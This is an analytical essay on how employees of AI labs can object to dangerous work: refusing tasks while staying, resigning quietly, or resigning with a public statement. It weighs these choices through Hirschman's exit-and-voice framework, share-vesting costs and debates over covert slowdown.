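# Refusing to work, resigning quietly and resigning publicly: how AI-lab employees register objection

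## Three ways to object and the terms on which AI-lab staff are employed

A few companies known as AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some of their employees think that part of the work is dangerous or wrong. These employees can stay and decline that work, leave without saying why, or leave with a public statement. People disagree about which of these does the most good. The dispute took its present form in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and, as Fortune (2026) reported, two people still at the company publicly confirmed some of what he had said.

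Ruth, an invented example, has worked for eighteen months as an engineer at an AI lab in San Francisco. Her manager asks her to lead a project that will train the company's next model to do AI research with little supervision. She believes that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that building it would be wrong.

Suppose Ruth refuses. On Monday she tells her manager that she will not do this project, explains why and offers to carry on with her other work. Her team knows by the end of the week, but nobody outside the company does. The company can then argue with her, give the project to somebody else, change it, move her to another team or dismiss her. It continues to pay her while it decides. Ruth can still take up the project the following week, and the company can still drop it, although her manager will probably not forget the conversation.

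Now suppose Ruth resigns and keeps the reason to herself. The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which calls on lab staff to quit, includes a template resignation email. The sender resigns with immediate effect, wishes the manager well and signs off as a "loyal friend", without mentioning AI. If Ruth sent it, her manager could assume she left because of exhaustion or a better offer, and the company would only have to fill her post. Ruth would have to find other work, and she would be unlikely to get back her post or the shares she gave up. She could still explain her reasons a year later, though by then fewer people may care.

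If Ruth publishes her reasons on the day she leaves, her colleagues, the company's executives, its rivals and any interested reporter learn them at the same time. The company must then decide whether to answer her, and colleagues who agree with her must decide whether to say so. She cannot take back her departure, and in practice she cannot take back her statement either, because a retraction would also be news.

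If Ruth refuses work in March, she can still resign in June, quietly or publicly, whereas resigning first would rule out refusing later. This makes refusal seem the cautious first step, but it also gives the company a chance to fire her before she resigns, on a date and for a stated reason of its choosing.

### What counts as refusing, and what does not

Quiet refusal means staying employed while openly declining some or all work on moral grounds, and telling managers or colleagues but not the public. It may still attract a lot of attention inside the company. An employee might decline a single project, or stop all work until the company halts its training runs, the large computations that produce a new model.

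Quiet resignation means leaving because of an objection without stating the objection publicly. An engineer who sends the chief executive a ten-page memo on the last day and says nothing to outsiders has resigned quietly, though a leak of the memo would change that. Public resignation means leaving and stating the objection publicly at or near the time of departure. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist at Google, resigned publicly in 2018 over the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. An employee who refuses to work, is dismissed and then talks to reporters doesn't fit any of the three categories exactly. The case still matters because much of the argument for refusing depends on what would follow from such a dismissal.

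Covert slowdown is easy to confuse with quiet refusal, but it involves deception because the employee deliberately works badly or slowly while appearing to cooperate. *OpenAI employees*, a post from 2026, urged the company's staff to stop doing good work, in a week when the company's popularity had fallen abruptly. Some readers called the proposal dishonourable; others thought slacking was reasonable for an employee who could do more good by staying than by quitting. More elaborate suggestions also circulated that year, including promising that a breakthrough was close while letting the schedule slip, assigning the weakest colleagues to the hardest parts of a project, and responding to every small mishap with a burdensome new procedure.

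Ruth's manager can respond to a refusal because the manager knows about it and the reason for it. A covert slowdown leaves the manager with a late project and a false explanation for the delay. Because the objection is hidden, it can't persuade anyone, and the slowdown can only work through the delay it causes. If the company discovers the slowdown, colleagues also have reason to doubt the next person who objects honestly.

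An employee who complains internally, rather than refusing, tells managers that a project is wrong but does the work anyway, perhaps under protest. Companies have routine ways of receiving complaints, and a manager can thank the employee, promise to pass the point on and lose nothing. But when an employee refuses, the manager has a task that nobody is doing.

Whistleblowing means disclosing information about wrongdoing, usually to a regulator, a legislature or the press. Frances Haugen, a former data scientist at Facebook, became a whistleblower by revealing the company's own research on how its platform amplified hate and misinformation. Ruth may have no wrongdoing to disclose. If her company is breaking no law and has proudly announced the project, her objection is a moral judgement about facts that are already public. An employee can combine whistleblowing with any of the three choices,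 and the law often treats the disclosure differently from the refusal or resignation that accompanies it.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for these choices in a 1970 book. People who are dissatisfied with a firm, a party or a state can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. An unhappy diner, for example, can stop going to the restaurant or complain to the manager. In Hirschman's account, loyalty is whatever makes people slower to leave.

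Hirschman (1974) returned to the argument of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and contrasted the detailed information that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Ruth's short email fits that description. Exit can even fail to show that anyone is unhappy. If dissatisfied customers move among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. AI labs hire from one another, so a lab that loses a worried researcher to a rival may recruit an equally worried one from that rival a month later, and neither lab would notice a problem from its staff numbers.

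The 1974 paper also corrected the book's assumption that people lose nothing by leaving unless loyalty gets in the way. Hirschman now pointed to firms that spend time and money training a specialised supplier. Such a firm loses that investment if it switches, so it has good reason to complain first. Ruth is in a similar position with her shares. Voice can also be less of a burden than it appears, because people sometimes find taking part rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. Hirschman expected customers to leave if a food product tasted worse but to protest if it endangered health. By that reasoning, fears about AI safety should bring out more voice than a quarrel over pay would.

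Hirschman's example of universities that owned shares in companies they disapproved of is closer to Ruth's problem. Wall Street advised unhappy shareholders to sell. But when campaigners in the early 1970s pressed universities over pollution and racial discrimination, the universities generally kept their shares and tried to influence the companies. Hirschman cited *The Ethical Investor*, by John Simon and colleagues, which warned that selling objectionable shares tends to encourage illusions about moral purity. The book recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

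Applied to an AI lab, that argument favors objecting from inside before resigning. But the parallel is imperfect, because an engineer who stays may spend every day building what she objects to, whereas a university that keeps its shares does no work for the company.

Quiet refusal fills that gap, and it fits neither of Hirschman's terms cleanly because it combines them. Ruth uses voice by stating her objection, but she also withdraws her labour from one project, and the project loses her whether or not anybody finds her reasons convincing. She has exited a task while remaining in the organisation. Hirschman's scheme also began with customers, whom a firm does not normally dismiss for complaining. Managers have authority over staff and may hear an objection as disloyalty, so Ruth's employer can respond to her voice by forcing her out. Researchers on employment later added a further response,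 neglect, for people who neither leave nor speak up and let their work slide, and covert slowdown is a deliberate form of it.

How one employee's exit affects other people's voice is less settled. Hirschman at first thought that departures relieve discontent and so weaken protest. He revised this view after the events of 1989 in East Germany, when mass emigration prompted people who wanted to stay to demonstrate for change. A resignation from an AI lab could plausibly have either effect. It might remove the lab's most outspoken critic, or it might prompt colleagues to speak up.

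### Fefer's grid: breaking and binding

A newer scheme comes from the movement against democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democratic institutions by elected governments. Adam Fefer, a political scientist at the Horizons Project, published it in August 2025 in a guide called *Shifting Pillar Loyalties*. The "pillars" are the groups whose cooperation keeps a government in power, such as civil servants, police, businesses and churches. Fefer places people in a pillar who withdraw support in a grid of six cells, based on whether they break from the institution or stay to change it (which Fefer calls "binding") and whether they speak, act or stand in the way.

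In Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift*, Fefer and a colleague illustrate the terms with American cases. Speaking suits people the public already listens to, such as politicians and religious leaders. Acting covers campaigning and demonstrating. Standing in the way means refusing to comply, as when a business bars immigration agents from its premises or a police officer refuses to make a politically motivated arrest. Their example of breaking is the Social Security Administration staff who resigned rather than give DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, access to sensitive records. Their example of binding is the Ohio National Guard members who used encrypted group chats to discuss their unwillingness to join politicised deployments.

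Public resignation fits the grid as breaking by speaking, and quiet refusal fits as binding by standing in the way. Quiet resignation is harder to place, because Fefer's guide defines breaking as leaving visibly and publicly, and a quiet resigner leaves with as little fuss as possible. The nearest cell is breaking by standing in the way, since the company loses the person's labour. But the Social Security staff resigned over a particular demand, so anyone who knew of the demand could work out their reason, whereas Ruth's manager could not work out hers from her email.

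Fefer's terms also help explain why public resignations dominate the discussion of AI labs. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats*, published in March 2026, counts staying in a job while refusing specific directives as a shift of loyalty in its own right, and suggests that binding is harder to observe than breaking but perhaps more common. Anyone who collects cases from news reports will therefore find many resignations and few refusals, whatever the real numbers are. The article also warns that someone who resigns over a policy may be replaced by someone more sympathetic to it, so Ruth's replacement might be glad to lead the project.

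The scheme needs care when applied outside politics. A police officer who refuses an unlawful order can appeal to a constitution that also binds the chief, while Ruth has an employment contract and her conscience. The success rates researchers give for breaking and binding also come from governments rather than companies.

### The terms of employment

Most US employees work at will, meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any lawful reason, without explaining why. This is the default rule in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Laws against discrimination and retaliation limit it, and an individual contract can too, but a moral objection does not by itself make a dismissal unlawful. An engineer whose work visa is tied to the employer may also have to leave the country after losing the job.

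Much of the pay at an AI lab comes as company shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over time. Suppose an employee named Ruth is offered 4,800 shares over four years. A quarter vest after twelve months and the rest in equal monthly portions, a common arrangement at US technology companies. After eighteen months she owns 1,800 shares. If she left then, she would give up the other 3,000, worth $600,000 at $200 a share.

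She forfeits the same amount whether she resigns quietly or publicly. Refusing to work postpones the loss, because another 100 shares vest each month the company keeps her on. If she is dismissed after six months, she will have received $120,000 in shares that she would have lost by resigning on the first day. Some contracts add a signing bonus that the employee must repay if she leaves within a year. *Do you work at an AI lab?* calls such terms "questionable", but a new recruit would still have to take the repayment into account.

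A nondisparagement clause forbids an employee or former employee to criticise the company. It differs from a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets. Under a confidentiality clause, Ruth could not describe the unreleased model, but she could say that she thought the company reckless. A broad nondisparagement clause would forbid her to express that opinion, even if she based it entirely on public facts. Companies often ask departing employees to sign these clauses in exchange for money or other benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing put shares worth a large sum at risk. When a former employee stays silent, outsiders usually cannot tell whether that person has no criticisms or has agreed not to voice them.

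An employer that wants neither to give in to an objector nor to dismiss them can sideline them, keeping them on the payroll but away from important work and decisions. Ruth might keep her title and salary while her manager stopped inviting her to planning meetings and gave her an unimportant project. No single step looks like punishment. Sidelining her costs the company one salary, which a rich company will hardly notice, and Ruth has no dismissal to tell anyone about.

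How easily a company can accommodate an employee who refuses work depends partly on the kind of work. Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful, for instance by training them to write better code or pursue longer tasks. Safety work is meant to make them behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Many managers could agree to a capabilities engineer's request to move to a safety team. But the two kinds of work overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and some critics hold that much safety work merely helps companies release stronger models sooner. An employee who shares that view has no team in the company to transfer to, so she can only refuse to work at all.

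The table compares the three choices for someone in Ruth's position. Its entries are expectations that follow from the definitions and the terms of employment, and the evidence may overturn any of them.

| Expected result | Quiet refusal | Quiet resignation | Public resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict inside the company | High, and renewed with each task declined | Low | Sharp at the announcement; may continue among those who stay |
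| Visibility | Managers and colleagues; outsiders only after a leak or a dismissal | The departure is visible, the reason is not | Colleagues and the public learn the reason together |
| Cost to the employee | Strain, sidelining and risk of dismissal, while pay and vesting continue | Salary and unvested shares | Salary and unvested shares, plus possible harm to later job prospects and legal risk |
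| Reversibility | High until the company acts | Departure hard to reverse; silence can end later | Low for both departure and statement |
| Control of timing | Employee chooses the start, company can choose the end | Employee | Employee, until others begin to respond |

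## The case for refusing the work and staying until fired

An employee who refuses work lets the company decide when she leaves. The case for refusing anyway rests on a bet that the company will not want to fire her. A proposal for this kind of refusal spread in September 2026 among people worried about AI risk, who were arguing over whether other lab employees should follow Coxon. The idea was that staff should stop doing harmful work, say why, and let the executives decide whether to fire them.

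Suppose Ruth has told her whole team that she won't help train the AI-research model, and her manager fires her that afternoon. Her teammates now have to decide what they think of a boss who wouldn't hear her out, and so do the company's investors if the news spreads. Most managers can foresee this, so they would talk to her first and look for something to change. On this account, the company either makes some concession or fires her and loses trust.

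AI labs have more of that trust to lose than most employers. Their leaders present themselves as thoughtful people doing their best with a dangerous technology, and many of the most talented researchers joined partly for that reason. By the autumn of 2026, executives could not take this goodwill for granted. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies. But an engineer eighteen months into the job cannot worry executives in the same way, and the proposal itself assumes that colleagues already respect the person refusing.

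Firing Ruth might also frighten everyone else into silence. Defenders of refusal concede this in the short term, but they expect the fear to fade by the next moral controversy, while staff continue to doubt the leaders' stated values. That is plausible, but they give no example, and a fast-growing company soon employs many people who never knew the person it fired.

Refusing the work also keeps Ruth's position from going to someone with fewer scruples, so the team still has a member who objects. But her manager can give her project to another engineer, and how much that slows the work depends on how hard she is to replace.

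Supporters also claim that refusing is a more convincing sign of sincerity than leaving, because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the consequences. Someone who resigns takes a single loss, while a refuser risks dismissal every day and gets a reputation as someone who might stop work on principle, which could make it harder to raise money for a new lab or get a job at an existing one. They cite Kokotajlo, whose warnings carried more weight because he put money at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's nondisparagement clause.

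The claim that refusing costs more than resigning is wrong if we count only shares. Ruth forfeits $600,000 in unvested shares if she resigns today. If she refuses instead and faces a 10% chance of dismissal each month, she would collect on average eight or nine more monthly instalments of $20,000, about $172,000 in all, so her expected loss would be about $428,000. A higher monthly risk would increase that loss, but never beyond $600,000, and she would draw a salary until she was dismissed. So if refusing is worse for her overall, it must be because of strain and damage to her career.

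This part of the argument conflicts with another of its premises, that AI will transform the world so soon that nobody's CV will matter much. If so, ruining a career is a small sacrifice. Kokotajlo is also an awkward example, because he resigned. A refuser could give up money in a similar way by donating her salary, and some versions of the plan include this.

### One task or all work

The proposal has two versions. In the narrow version, an employee refuses an assignment that is plainly wrong. The total version is for an employee whose own tasks look innocent but who believes her company does serious and persistent harm. She refuses all work until the harm stops, which at OpenAI or Anthropic would mean until the company halts its training runs.

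If Ruth refuses to work on one project, her colleagues can look at that project and argue about her reason for refusing. She still writes code they rely on, and they can go on thinking that their own work is fine. If she refuses to work at all, many of them will conclude that she is not doing her job and sympathise with the boss who fires her. She is also accusing everyone who keeps working, even though she draws a salary just as they do.

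Her manager can negotiate over the narrow version by reassigning her, reducing the project's scope or adding a review. He can't stop the company's training runs, and a chief executive who did so would be suspending the main business. An earlier proposal that AI researchers strike, refusing capabilities work until safety research caught up, had the same problem. An employer can settle an ordinary strike by raising pay or improving conditions, but these strikers would object to the job itself, so in effect they would be asking for a transfer or resigning. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?* suggested striking until the labs dropped capabilities research in favour of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Another reader replied that a strike at that point would only get people fired.

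The total version does have logic on its side. The tasks in a lab depend on one another, and on the strictest view even the cleaners and cafeteria staff help the company build dangerous models. Someone who believes this gains little by declining one project and moving to the next. But she has then also run out of things she is willing to do for the company, which makes it hard to explain why she shouldn't just leave. She can still hope for damaging headlines when it fires her. Unfortunately for her, "company fires engineer who did no work for two months" is a headline most companies could live with. (US labour law does not always share the colleagues' preference for partial refusals over complete ones.)

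A test for choosing which task to refuse comes from a slightly earlier argument about speaking out. *Safety researchers should take public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) urged lab employees who fear human extinction to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In the discussion that followed, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher recalled a time at OpenAI when they were roughly indifferent about leaving but still afraid of angering people enough to lose the job. The researcher suggested looking for actions for which dismissal would be "a clear example of the company leaders behaving unjustly". Punishment for such an action would then count as a win. Ruth's refusal to train the research model might pass this test, but refusing to fix the payroll software because the payroll keeps the lab running would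 not.

### Sidelining the refuser

A rich company can also do neither of the things that the proposal expects. It can sideline Ruth, wait until she misses a deadline or says something foolish, and dismiss her for that. Executives who understand how bad it looks to fire someone over a matter of conscience have good reason to do this. In the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that a lab would be unwise to fire people for speaking out, because it would risk "creating a martyr". The proposal needs the company to fire Ruth over her principles in order to make headlines, but the more such a firing would damage the company, the less likely it is to happen.

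Another participant in that discussion was willing to bet that labs had already fired several people in ways that made the labs look bad. The DeepMind researcher agreed that companies sometimes do dumb things, and thought this was more likely at less bureaucratic, more top-down ones like OpenAI. But a firing doesn't guarantee the headline the refuser wants. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI gave "breach of trust" as its reason for firing three people who accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

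Even if the company sidelines Ruth, she has got part of what she wanted, because she has stopped doing work she thinks is wrong. If it moves her to safety research that she considers useful, both sides may be content, though the company doesn't have to change anything else. She can also regain some control over timing by setting herself a deadline, such as resigning and publishing her reasons if nothing has changed by June. The company could still act first, but it could no longer keep her waiting indefinitely.

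Refusing would be more effective if more employees did it. A lab can easily absorb one sidelined employee, but with forty it would be hard to hide the refusals from the rest of the staff or keep the schedule from slipping. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?* thought AI would probably kill everyone, but still advised worried employees to stay so that they would be there when many lab workers pressed their bosses for a pause. Others have suggested organising a union, since employees who don't care about AI safety may still want a source of power in the company besides its shareholders. Neither idea helps Ruth decide what to do if she is the only one refusing this month.

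The months of waiting would be unpleasant. Even people who like the strategy warn of pressure from managers, rumours, and colleagues who start to play down the refuser's achievements. Refusing could also harm other safety researchers. The DeepMind researcher worried less about dismissal than about senior figures coming to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", which would make it harder for any of them to influence a particular decision. The researcher was talking about bad publicity, but an open refusal within the lab could have the same effect.

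At least one person seems to have managed something like this, joining OpenAI already committed to avoiding harmful work, including capabilities work. This shows that a lab can accommodate such an employee, but the same person calls the experience unusual because OpenAI's culture was different then, the first manager was extremely relaxed, and the newcomer already had a reputation in machine learning. Someone who arrives with such a commitment also has no project to hand back, whereas Ruth would be declining work that her manager had already planned around.

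### Deciding which work is wrong

Ruth's assignment makes the choice look easier than it usually is. Much lab work consists of small technical jobs whose eventual use is unclear, and people with the same fears judge them differently. An Anthropic employee in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and said a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. Yet this employee works on capabilities, and thinks the work is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence. Someone who reasons this way could share all of Ruth's fears and still accept the project she turned down.

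Transferring to safety work also doesn't settle the matter for an employee who shares the critics' doubts about that work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* responds to a recruit who says, "I'll simply refuse to work directly on capabilities," by arguing that the vast majority of the labs' safety work enables or excuses building ever more powerful models and doesn't address the hard problems of alignment.

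Refusing work is harder for people who already hold safety jobs, because their managers rarely ask them to do anything that sounds evil. If such an employee stops work over the company's general direction, the company can wait for a convenient moment to fire them and say, with some justice, that they refused to do safety research. That employee might do better to resign over a specific decision, when outsiders can see why they left.

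Some critics of the proposal therefore wanted people in the field to agree on a standard of conduct before discussing tactics. A standard would help employees who refuse work. If Ruth's manager knew that the next three engineers would also turn the project down, he would have less reason to treat her as the problem. But she doesn't need a complete theory of harmful work to decline a flagrantly harmful project, just as an accountant doesn't need a theory of fraud to refuse to forge an invoice. This answer limits the advice to employees with flagrantly harmful assignments, and most lab staff may never receive one.

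### What staying does for the company's reputation

It is much harder for outsiders to check that someone has stayed at a company, declined certain tasks, argued with colleagues and donated her salary than to check that she has left. Several parts of that plan happen in private, and an employee could drop one while believing she was still following the plan. Bagiński and Buteau describe how this happens to people who join a lab to improve it. These employees make one concession after another, each reasonable given the last, until they are justifying their presence by saying that somebody worse would take the job.

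The two recommend that anyone tempted by a good role at a harmful organisation ask people with sound judgement to criticise the plan. A refuser could do the same, and could give a friend outside the company a written list of the kinds of work she will decline. This would do more to keep her from deceiving herself than to convince strangers. But the colleagues whom a quiet refusal is meant to influence need little proof, since they can see who is working on what.

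The complaint that staying lends the company respectability is harder to answer. A company benefits from every respected person on its staff, including those who do no harmful work themselves. This is especially true of alignment researchers, because labs cite their research to justify continuing such risky development. One participant in the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance* argued that if these researchers all resigned together and said why, policymakers would be much more likely to see that something was wrong, so the researchers should not give the labs their implicit approval lightly.

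The DeepMind researcher doubted that their departure would do so much damage. Much ordinary product work involves getting models to do what users want, and a policymaker could easily mistake it for alignment research. Most of the people who do this work don't worry about extinction and wouldn't quit, so a lab could present them as its safety effort. I find this fairly persuasive for one departure but less so for a mass resignation, which would itself be news.

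Ruth still lacks a full answer while her refusal stays secret, because outsiders will keep counting her among the people who find the company acceptable. She could fix this by saying publicly that she works there and wants the race to stop, which is roughly what Bagiński and Buteau ask of lab employees. She would then face some of the risks of a public resignation while still depending on the company for her pay.

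A related question is why someone who thinks people shouldn't join a lab would tell existing staff to stay. The usual answer is that existing staff have credibility with their colleagues. This seems to recommend joining, working obediently for a year to earn credibility, and then refusing. Supporters can reject that plan because it would require a year of the work they object to. Existing staff can't undo the work they have already done, but they can at least use the credibility it earned them.

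### Refusing in secret

Covert slowdown appeals to people who want to withhold their work without a confrontation. The post *OpenAI employees* called for it in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US military that many people thought unethical. Others were saying at the time that the company's staff had a duty to quit, and the post presented slacking as a smaller demand.

Its critics thought this ranking was backwards. They said quitting over a disagreement is ordinary, while staying in order to deceive people needs a far stronger justification. One argued that every contract includes an implicit promise that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other. An employee with no honourable way to leave might face a conflict between preventing harm and keeping that promise. But employment is at will, and an OpenAI engineer can make decent money elsewhere, so on this view she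 can avoid both wrongs by leaving.

Defenders of slacking replied that an employee agrees to do certain work for certain pay, not to serve the employer's interests in general. The critic answered that some companies recruit people by appealing to a shared mission, which makes the unspoken promise stronger. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and an employee could sincerely believe that disobeying its leaders would serve that mission better. Defenders also said that OpenAI had broken trust first, by starting as a philanthropic project and then turning to profit and military work. The critic accepted this point as legitimate, but wanted anyone recommending underhand methods to present that evidence first.

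Another critic distinguished benevolence, or doing good for people, from trustworthiness, which means dealing fairly even with people one doesn't much care about. Someone who turns on an employer halfway through an agreement gives friends and future partners reason to wonder whether they will be next. A defender compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other, and said nobody should keep cooperating with a player who keeps betraying. But if players can make mistakes or misread each other, both may honestly believe the other betrayed them first.

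Being able to resign settles the matter for an employee who only wants to avoid taking part in the work, but not fully for one who wants to delay a dangerous project, since her resignation might delay nothing. If she secretly slows the project instead, she has to show that slowing it would do enough good to justify the deception, and she must judge this alone because she can't ask her colleagues. The company may also release a less safe system with little delay if some employees secretly stop working carefully while others continue.

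A commenter called Lorxus brought up work-to-rule, a form of protest in which employees do exactly what their duties require and no more. One participant thought it was probably justified against an evil employer but doubted that anything beyond it was. An employee can work to rule without lying, but she still deceives her manager if she lets the manager think she is trying her hardest. If she announces that she will do the minimum and explains why, her protest is close to quiet refusal.

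*OpenAI employees* also suggested that people the company fired could earn respect by saying, "I was fired for refusing to work on unethical projects." Someone who had hidden the slowdown could not honestly say this, because she had never refused anything, but Ruth could if she had told her manager on the Monday.

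## The case for resigning with a public statement

If Ruth resigns and publishes her reasons, the company can no longer sideline her or wait for her to miss a deadline. Advocates of public resignation like that it is easy to explain. She worked there, she has left, and she has said why, and a reporter can confirm the first two facts with a phone call. People who read the news also know that others have read it, so a colleague who agrees with her can bring it up at lunch without first finding out who has heard. A refusal that spreads by rumour doesn't have this effect, because each person hears a slightly different version.

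Ruth also chooses the date and the explanation. People who advise would-be resigners suggest finding an interested journalist first, since a newspaper will put more effort into an exclusive than into an announcement its rivals can report the same afternoon. She would then have to keep her plan secret at work for a few weeks, though this is a much smaller secret than a covert slowdown requires.

An employee who has resigned can say what she thinks without asking the company's permission. Large companies generally decide which employees may talk to the press, and their communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it goes out. An employee who embarrasses the company in one interview may not get permission for another. A former employee can give interviews, testify to a legislature or start an organisation. Former lab staff founded many of the best-known non-profits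 working on AI safety, and the credibility they gained from working at a lab helped them raise money. But someone who resigned quietly would have that credibility too.

Resigning also ends Ruth's contribution to the work and removes whatever respectability she lends the company. One advocate compares respected staff to Lot in the Book of Genesis, because God does not destroy Sodom until Lot has left. A quiet resignation would also remove Ruth's share of this protection, but few outsiders would notice.

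### How organisations tame the critics who stay

Hirschman gave a reason to doubt that critics keep much influence by staying. In his 1970 book he asked why American officials so rarely resigned in protest, even when they thought the Vietnam War was a mistake. Part of his answer came from James Thomson, a former official who had seen how President Johnson's administration dealt with doubters. Each doubter became the man everyone expected to argue against the bombing. Speaking up cleared his conscience and let his superiors feel that they had listened, but they could easily discount what he said because they knew it beforehand. They also let him speak on the understanding that he was a member of the team, which meant giving up in advance his strongest means of influence, the threat to resign in protest.

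Ruth's manager could do the same to her without any bad intention. He could invite her to every planning meeting, ask for the safety perspective, thank her for her objections and approve the training run without changing anything.

Hirschman also saw that the case for staying can become more persuasive as an organisation gets worse. An official who believes he is holding back a dangerous government will feel more needed as the danger rises, so he stays in response to news that ought to make him leave. Someone at an AI lab who thinks its models could kill everyone can easily reason this way, and may occasionally be right. If Hirschman's account is correct, a critic who stays should at least be willing to leave and let the managers know it. The managers will believe this only if some critics do leave.

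Staying may also change what Ruth believes. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, the campaigner Holly Elmore (2025) told employees who hoped to influence a lab that they were deluded and should quit. In her view, one recruit can't change a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy and a race to win. She called such employees "frogboiled", after the fable of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. A commenter called Jason added that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, although the total influence exerted within a group must equal the total received. This doesn't settle the question for any one person, but a newcomer with a thousand colleagues is probably influenced more than they influence others.

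Another participant in these debates described a friend who had thought hard about working at OpenAI, concluded that the work was good for alignment, and later quit. Within a few months the friend was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed. This change of mind doesn't show which opinion was distorted. The friend may finally have been seeing clearly, but people who leave a lab also find new peers, whose opinions can influence theirs.

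Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, planned for the danger. He intended to keep talking to people with a variety of views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He would not promise to keep the same opinions, because his new colleagues might turn out to be right.

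### Losing the most worried staff

If everyone who takes the danger seriously resigns, the company is left with the people who don't. Hirschman saw a similar problem in the Nigerian railways. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks. Public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly felt the lost business, and they heard fewer complaints. Hirschman wrote that voice was "fatally weakened by exit of the most quality-conscious customers". A rich AI lab can likewise do without one engineer, and its managers may meet less opposition in planning meetings after she leaves.

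One opponent of shaming lab staff into quitting guessed that it would slow AI by 1% and cut awareness of the risk within the field by 10%. The figures are only illustrative, but an example shows how they could arise. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried and ten of them resign, the lab loses 1% of its researchers and 10% of its worried ones. If it replaces them with people who don't worry, the worried share falls from 10% to 9%. Whether this small change matters depends on what the worried researchers were able to do.

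Some AI safety researchers have argued that even ten people inside a reckless lab could do useful work, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models, perhaps with 3% of its computing power. Critics have replied that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's job harder, so ten people without authority would get little done. One critic thought they would more likely have about 0.3% of the computing power, though even that might support some worthwhile research. One defender of the idea usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but thinks one departure matters much less at Anthropic, which has many. The objection that resigning removes useful safety staff is therefore strongest at the least cautious companies, which are also the ones advocates of resignation most want people to leave.

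Elmore expected that "almost nothing would change at the labs" if worried staff left and other people took their jobs. A reader asked why the companies then paid these staff so much, and another replied that they could be helping to build a lucrative product without making the company more careful. If worried staff have so little influence on a lab, most of the benefit of their leaving has to come from what they do next. Elmore hoped for a clearer and more effective movement outside the labs. Others say that staff who spend a year changing a company from within could instead spend it fighting the company from outside. One of them thinks Kokotajlo did more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have done by staying, and that the right choice depends on how "far gone" the company is.

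### Lost access and fading attention

Ruth's access ends with her job. She won't see the next model before its release or hear of a decision in time to object, and what she knows about the company will soon be out of date. Some lab employees say privately that they plan to raise the alarm if they see an imminent danger. Sceptics point out that labs will probably reserve the most sensitive information for senior staff, and that an employee who raises the alarm once may never see anything important again. That employee will therefore be tempted to wait for something worse. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to a legislator. These are good reasons not to join a lab in order to watch for danger, but they are weaker reasons for a senior researcher to give up access she already has.

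Public resignations may also lose force as they become more common. By September 2026 Fortune called dramatic ones "not uncommon" in the industry. Their audiences have not steadily shrunk, however. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 100 million for Coxon's seven months later. Lichtenberg thought timing explained much of the difference, because public opposition to data centres had grown in the meantime. A resigner therefore can't count on a large audience. Views also measure only attention, and people may be less alarmed by later warnings even if they still read them.

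### What the statement has to contain

A vague letter wastes much of the advantage of speaking publicly. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), didn't specify why he was leaving. That same week, Tech Brew (2026) doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely" would be the ones to stop a dangerous technology. When a letter gives no clear reason, readers can assume a personal one, such as a quarrel with a manager.

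Even people in the field can misread a farewell message. Several disagreed over whether one former OpenAI researcher had left because of the company's safety policies. The researcher explained that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor and bad safety policies had not. Someone leaving over poor security, for example, ought first to find out what protections exist and raise specific objections internally. This standard is demanding, but it would give her a good answer if anyone asked whether she had tried to fix the problem.

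Ruth's claim should be specific enough for her former colleagues to confirm or deny. They can't easily do that with "my company is reckless", but they can say whether the company has a tested way of controlling the research model it has announced. Coxon's criticism had some of this precision. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it but didn't call it fake.

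She also has to say why she is leaving now, since readers will wonder why she took the salary for eighteen months. She can say that her manager asked her to lead the project. An employee without such an event to cite could explain the timing more easily if they had already told people what would make them leave. Jason suggested that anyone who takes a lab job should publicly commit to conditions under which they would leave.

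Money can arouse suspicion even when the speaker is criticising the company, because many people think labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon could answer that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Ruth can't say this, because she keeps vested shares worth $360,000. She should disclose those shares, the ones she gives up, any job offer from a rival and any plan to raise money for a safety organisation. Inside the company, owning shares might help a critic, who can tell colleagues that doing the right thing will cost her money too. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in the company's interest, so they are more likely to trust someone with no stake in it.

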